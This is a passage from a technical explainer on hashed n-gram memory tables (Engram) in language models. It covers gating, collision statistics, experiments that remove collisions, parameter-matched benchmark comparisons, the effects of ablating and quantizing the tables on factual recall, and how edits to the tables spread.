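RMSNorm rescales a vector of d numbers to length √d, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Leaving aside some learned scaling factors, α is σ(√d · cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. With d = 2,560, a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.994, and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.006. Random vectors typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, which leaves the gate between 0.27 and 0.73. The gate therefore shuts out an irrelevant row only if training has made the row's vector point away from the context vector.

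### How often sequences collide

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, give the sizes of the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model has 99,092 token numbers after merging and looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens in each of two layers. It uses 48 tables in total, with about 16 million rows each.

| Length | Possible sequences | Possible sequences per row |
|---|---|---|
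| 2 tokens | 9.8 billion | 614 |
| 3 tokens | 970 trillion | 61 million |
| 4 tokens | 96 billion billion | 6 trillion |

Most of these sequences never occur in any text, so the table greatly overstates the crowding. Chen and colleagues counted lookups over 115 million tokens and found that half the rows in a two-token table were never used. With random hashing, the share of unused rows is e^(−n/m) for n different sequences and m rows, as in a Bloom filter with one hash function. If half the rows are unused, the text contains about 11 million different pairs, or 0.69 per row. The full training text must contain many more different pairs.

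Two given pairs have a 1 in 16 million chance of sharing a row in one table. If the hash functions behave independently, the chance that they share all eight of their rows is about 2 × 10^(−58). With 9.8 billion possible pairs, collisions are common in any one table, but the expected number of collisions across all eight rows is practically zero, so almost every sequence has its own combination of rows.

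Hash functions used in practice can produce more collisions than random ones. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports that collisions between two-token sequences rose sharply when the table size was close to a multiple of the vocabulary size. The paper recommends table sizes well away from those multiples.

### What training does with a shared row

Colliding sequences in Engram don't simply overwrite each other. Training adjusts a row a little every time any of its sequences appears. Suppose sequence A appears f_A times and would be best served by the vector u, while sequence B appears f_B times and needs w. If the loss is the squared distance from the wanted vector, the best shared row is

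(f_A · u + f_B · w) / (f_A + f_B)

If "of the" appears 990 times and "Tim Duncan" appears 10 times, and both share a row, the row is 99% the value that suits "of the". Repetition affects what the row stores, unlike in a Bloom filter, where adding the same item again changes nothing.

The value v for "Tim Duncan" is a sum of contributions from eight rows, so training can adjust seven of them to make up for the bad one. A Bloomier filter also gets correct sums from cells that several keys share, but it solves for the cells' contents exactly. Few rare names share a row with a very common phrase. In the two-token tables that Chen and colleagues examined, half of all lookups went to 0.33% of the rows. By chance, only about 2.6% of rare pairs would have even one of their eight rows in that group, and about 0.03% would have two.

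The gate can also reduce the influence of common phrases on a row's value during training, because the correction to that value is proportional to the gate. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a gate of 0.035 at the first word of the title and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Other things being equal, one appearance of a phrase with a gate of 0.25 changes a row's value about seven times as much as one with a gate of 0.035.

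The gate can weaken a retrieved vector that doesn't suit the context. For one row used for "a good", the sum of the squared gate values was 57 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, removing the gate was among the three changes that did the most harm.

These results show that the gate responds to context, not that it detects collisions. A gate scales the whole combined vector, so it can't remove one bad row without also weakening the good ones. Chen and colleagues also found that the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash depend on only one or two directions in each row of 256 numbers. Those directions may be enough to signal that a sequence is worth looking up, but they seem too few to check, as a hash table with keys would, which sequence a row belongs to.

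### Does removing collisions help?

Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, gave each of the 100,000 most frequent two-token sequences its own row, and did the same for three-token sequences. Lin used a minimal perfect hash function, which maps a fixed set of n keys to n rows without collisions. The function also returns a row for sequences outside that set, so the memory stores a short fingerprint of each row's sequence and checks for a match before using the row. Sequences that don't match are looked up in ordinary hashed tables.

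Lin compared this model with one that hashed everything, training each three times. Both had 313,567,232 parameters. The average loss was 4.4799 without collisions among frequent sequences and 4.4809 with collisions. The difference is about a tenth of the variation between runs. Reserving rows for only 20,000 or 50,000 sequences didn't lower the loss either.

One reason may be that frequent sequences rarely interfered with each other. The fully hashed model had two tables for each sequence length, with 500,000 rows in each. A sequence among the 100,000 most frequent had an 18% chance of sharing its row with another of them in a given table, and a 3% chance in both. Most of its collisions were with rarer sequences, which have little influence on a shared row.

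Lin proposes that collisions may even help, by stopping the model from fitting individual sequences too closely. Early in training, the models predicted text better after frequent sequences than after rare ones, but this later reversed. The reversal came 250 to 1,000 steps sooner in the models without collisions, and the gap afterwards was larger. Lin notes that this correlation doesn't establish the cause. The models were also small, with about 185 million parameters outside the tables, and were trained on only 82 million tokens.

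The experiment removed collisions where they probably matter least for factual recall. Chen and colleagues used each lookup's gate and the size of its row to estimate how much it contributes to the output. On PopQA, a test about often obscure people and works, rows used more than 1,000 times in the researchers' text sample accounted for 32% of two-token lookups in one layer but 3.8% of the contribution. Rows that were never used in the sample accounted for 14% of lookups and 23% of the contribution. Sharing a row can do the most harm to recall of rare names, and Lin's design left those names in the hashed tables. Even if recall of them improved, the average loss over ordinary text would hardly change.

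Lin's gates favoured frequent sequences, while those of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash favour rare ones. Lin calls this a mismatch because the gates were highest where the loss was highest. But a high loss may only mean that a token is hard to predict, and the memory could still help most there.

Other changes to the tables affect more than collisions. In *Tensorizing Engram*, Zhou, Gu and colleagues replaced the separate tables with components that sequences of different lengths share. Chen and colleagues report that this matches Engram's loss with 20% to 27% fewer parameters in the memory. The saving may come from sharing what "Michael Jordan" and "is Michael Jordan" have in common, rather than from avoiding collisions. Larger tables reduce collisions too, but they add parameters. Cheng and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily as they enlarged the memory from 258,000 slots to 10 million. The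 Qwen Team also found that larger tables kept lowering the loss, but scores on other tests levelled off.

### The same parameters with and without a table

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many MLP blocks (experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. They made the Engram model by removing 17 of the other model's 72 selectable experts in each layer and using the freed parameters for tables. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had larger tables and 39.5 billion parameters.

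| Test | No table | 5.7 billion parameters in tables | 18.5 billion in tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

In models of equal size, the hash table hardly improved recall of obscure facts, and the largest gain in these five tests was in reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the work the table saves. Ordinary models use several early layers to assemble a name from its tokens, as Pythia does with its partial hashing, while Engram looks up a vector for the name in one step. The internal vectors at layer 5 of the smaller Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without a table.

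There is also a limit to how much a table can replace. In smaller models of fixed total size, the loss was lowest when tables made up 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token, and it rose when tables made up much more.

Turning the table off after training has a far larger effect. The smaller Engram model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer. When Chen and colleagues did the same to the released models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 52.4% to 15.6% on PopQA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next fell from 39.6% to 26.7%.

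This shows where training put the facts, but not how much better a table stores them than ordinary weights do. A model trained with a table comes to depend on it, since its other layers have never had to work without it. The model trained without a table stored about as many obscure facts in its ordinary weights.

Rounding the tables instead of switching them off gives a rough idea of how much precision the facts need. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash normally uses about 8 bits for each of the 197 billion numbers in its tables. It scored 52.2% on PopQA with about 3 bits, 51.5% with 2 bits and 48.5% with 1 bit. At 1 bit, the score fell most for the least popular quarter of subjects, by 6.2 points, compared with 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. Facts about popular subjects are more likely to have a second copy in the ordinary weights, or to be recoverable from a rounded row.

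### Exact addresses and graded similarity

The misspelling "Michael Jordon" produces different tokens from "Michael Jordan", so Engram sends it to unrelated rows. Merging tokens handles differences in capitalization, but not misspellings, nicknames or added middle names. Ordinary weights can be more tolerant of such variations, as Qwen2.5-7B's neuron for Barack Obama was. In Engram, the two-token sequence "Michael Jordan" maps to the same rows in any sentence. The surrounding layers have to handle everything else, including names longer than the token sequences in the table.

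DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads 48 rows for each token, or about one in 16 million of the numbers in its tables, while an ordinary MLP layer uses all its weights. This affects how far an edit would spread. Suppose an editor changed the value for "Michael Jordan" by adjusting its eight two-token rows equally in one layer. With 0.69 pairs per row, five or six other pairs would each receive about an eighth of the change, and the rest would receive none. With the full training text, more pairs would be affected, but almost none by more than an eighth. In the earlier example with 10,000 neurons, one edit shifted a typical other fact by about 1%, and similar facts by more.

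The pairs that share a row with "Michael Jordan" may have nothing to do with him or with sport. *EngramEdit* avoids disturbing them by storing each edit in a separate memory under the exact token sequence, which also prevents edits from colliding with each other.

A model with a hash table can still make errors that look like confusion between similar facts. After Chen and colleagues rounded the tables to 1 bit, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attributed Anthony Burgess's novel *The Pianoplayers* to another novelist, Ellen Gilchrist. The row for the title had lost some detail, but the rest of the model could still use the question to produce an author's name. A plausible wrong answer therefore doesn't rule out hashing somewhere in the network, because later layers can turn a damaged or irrelevant row into an answer of the right kind.
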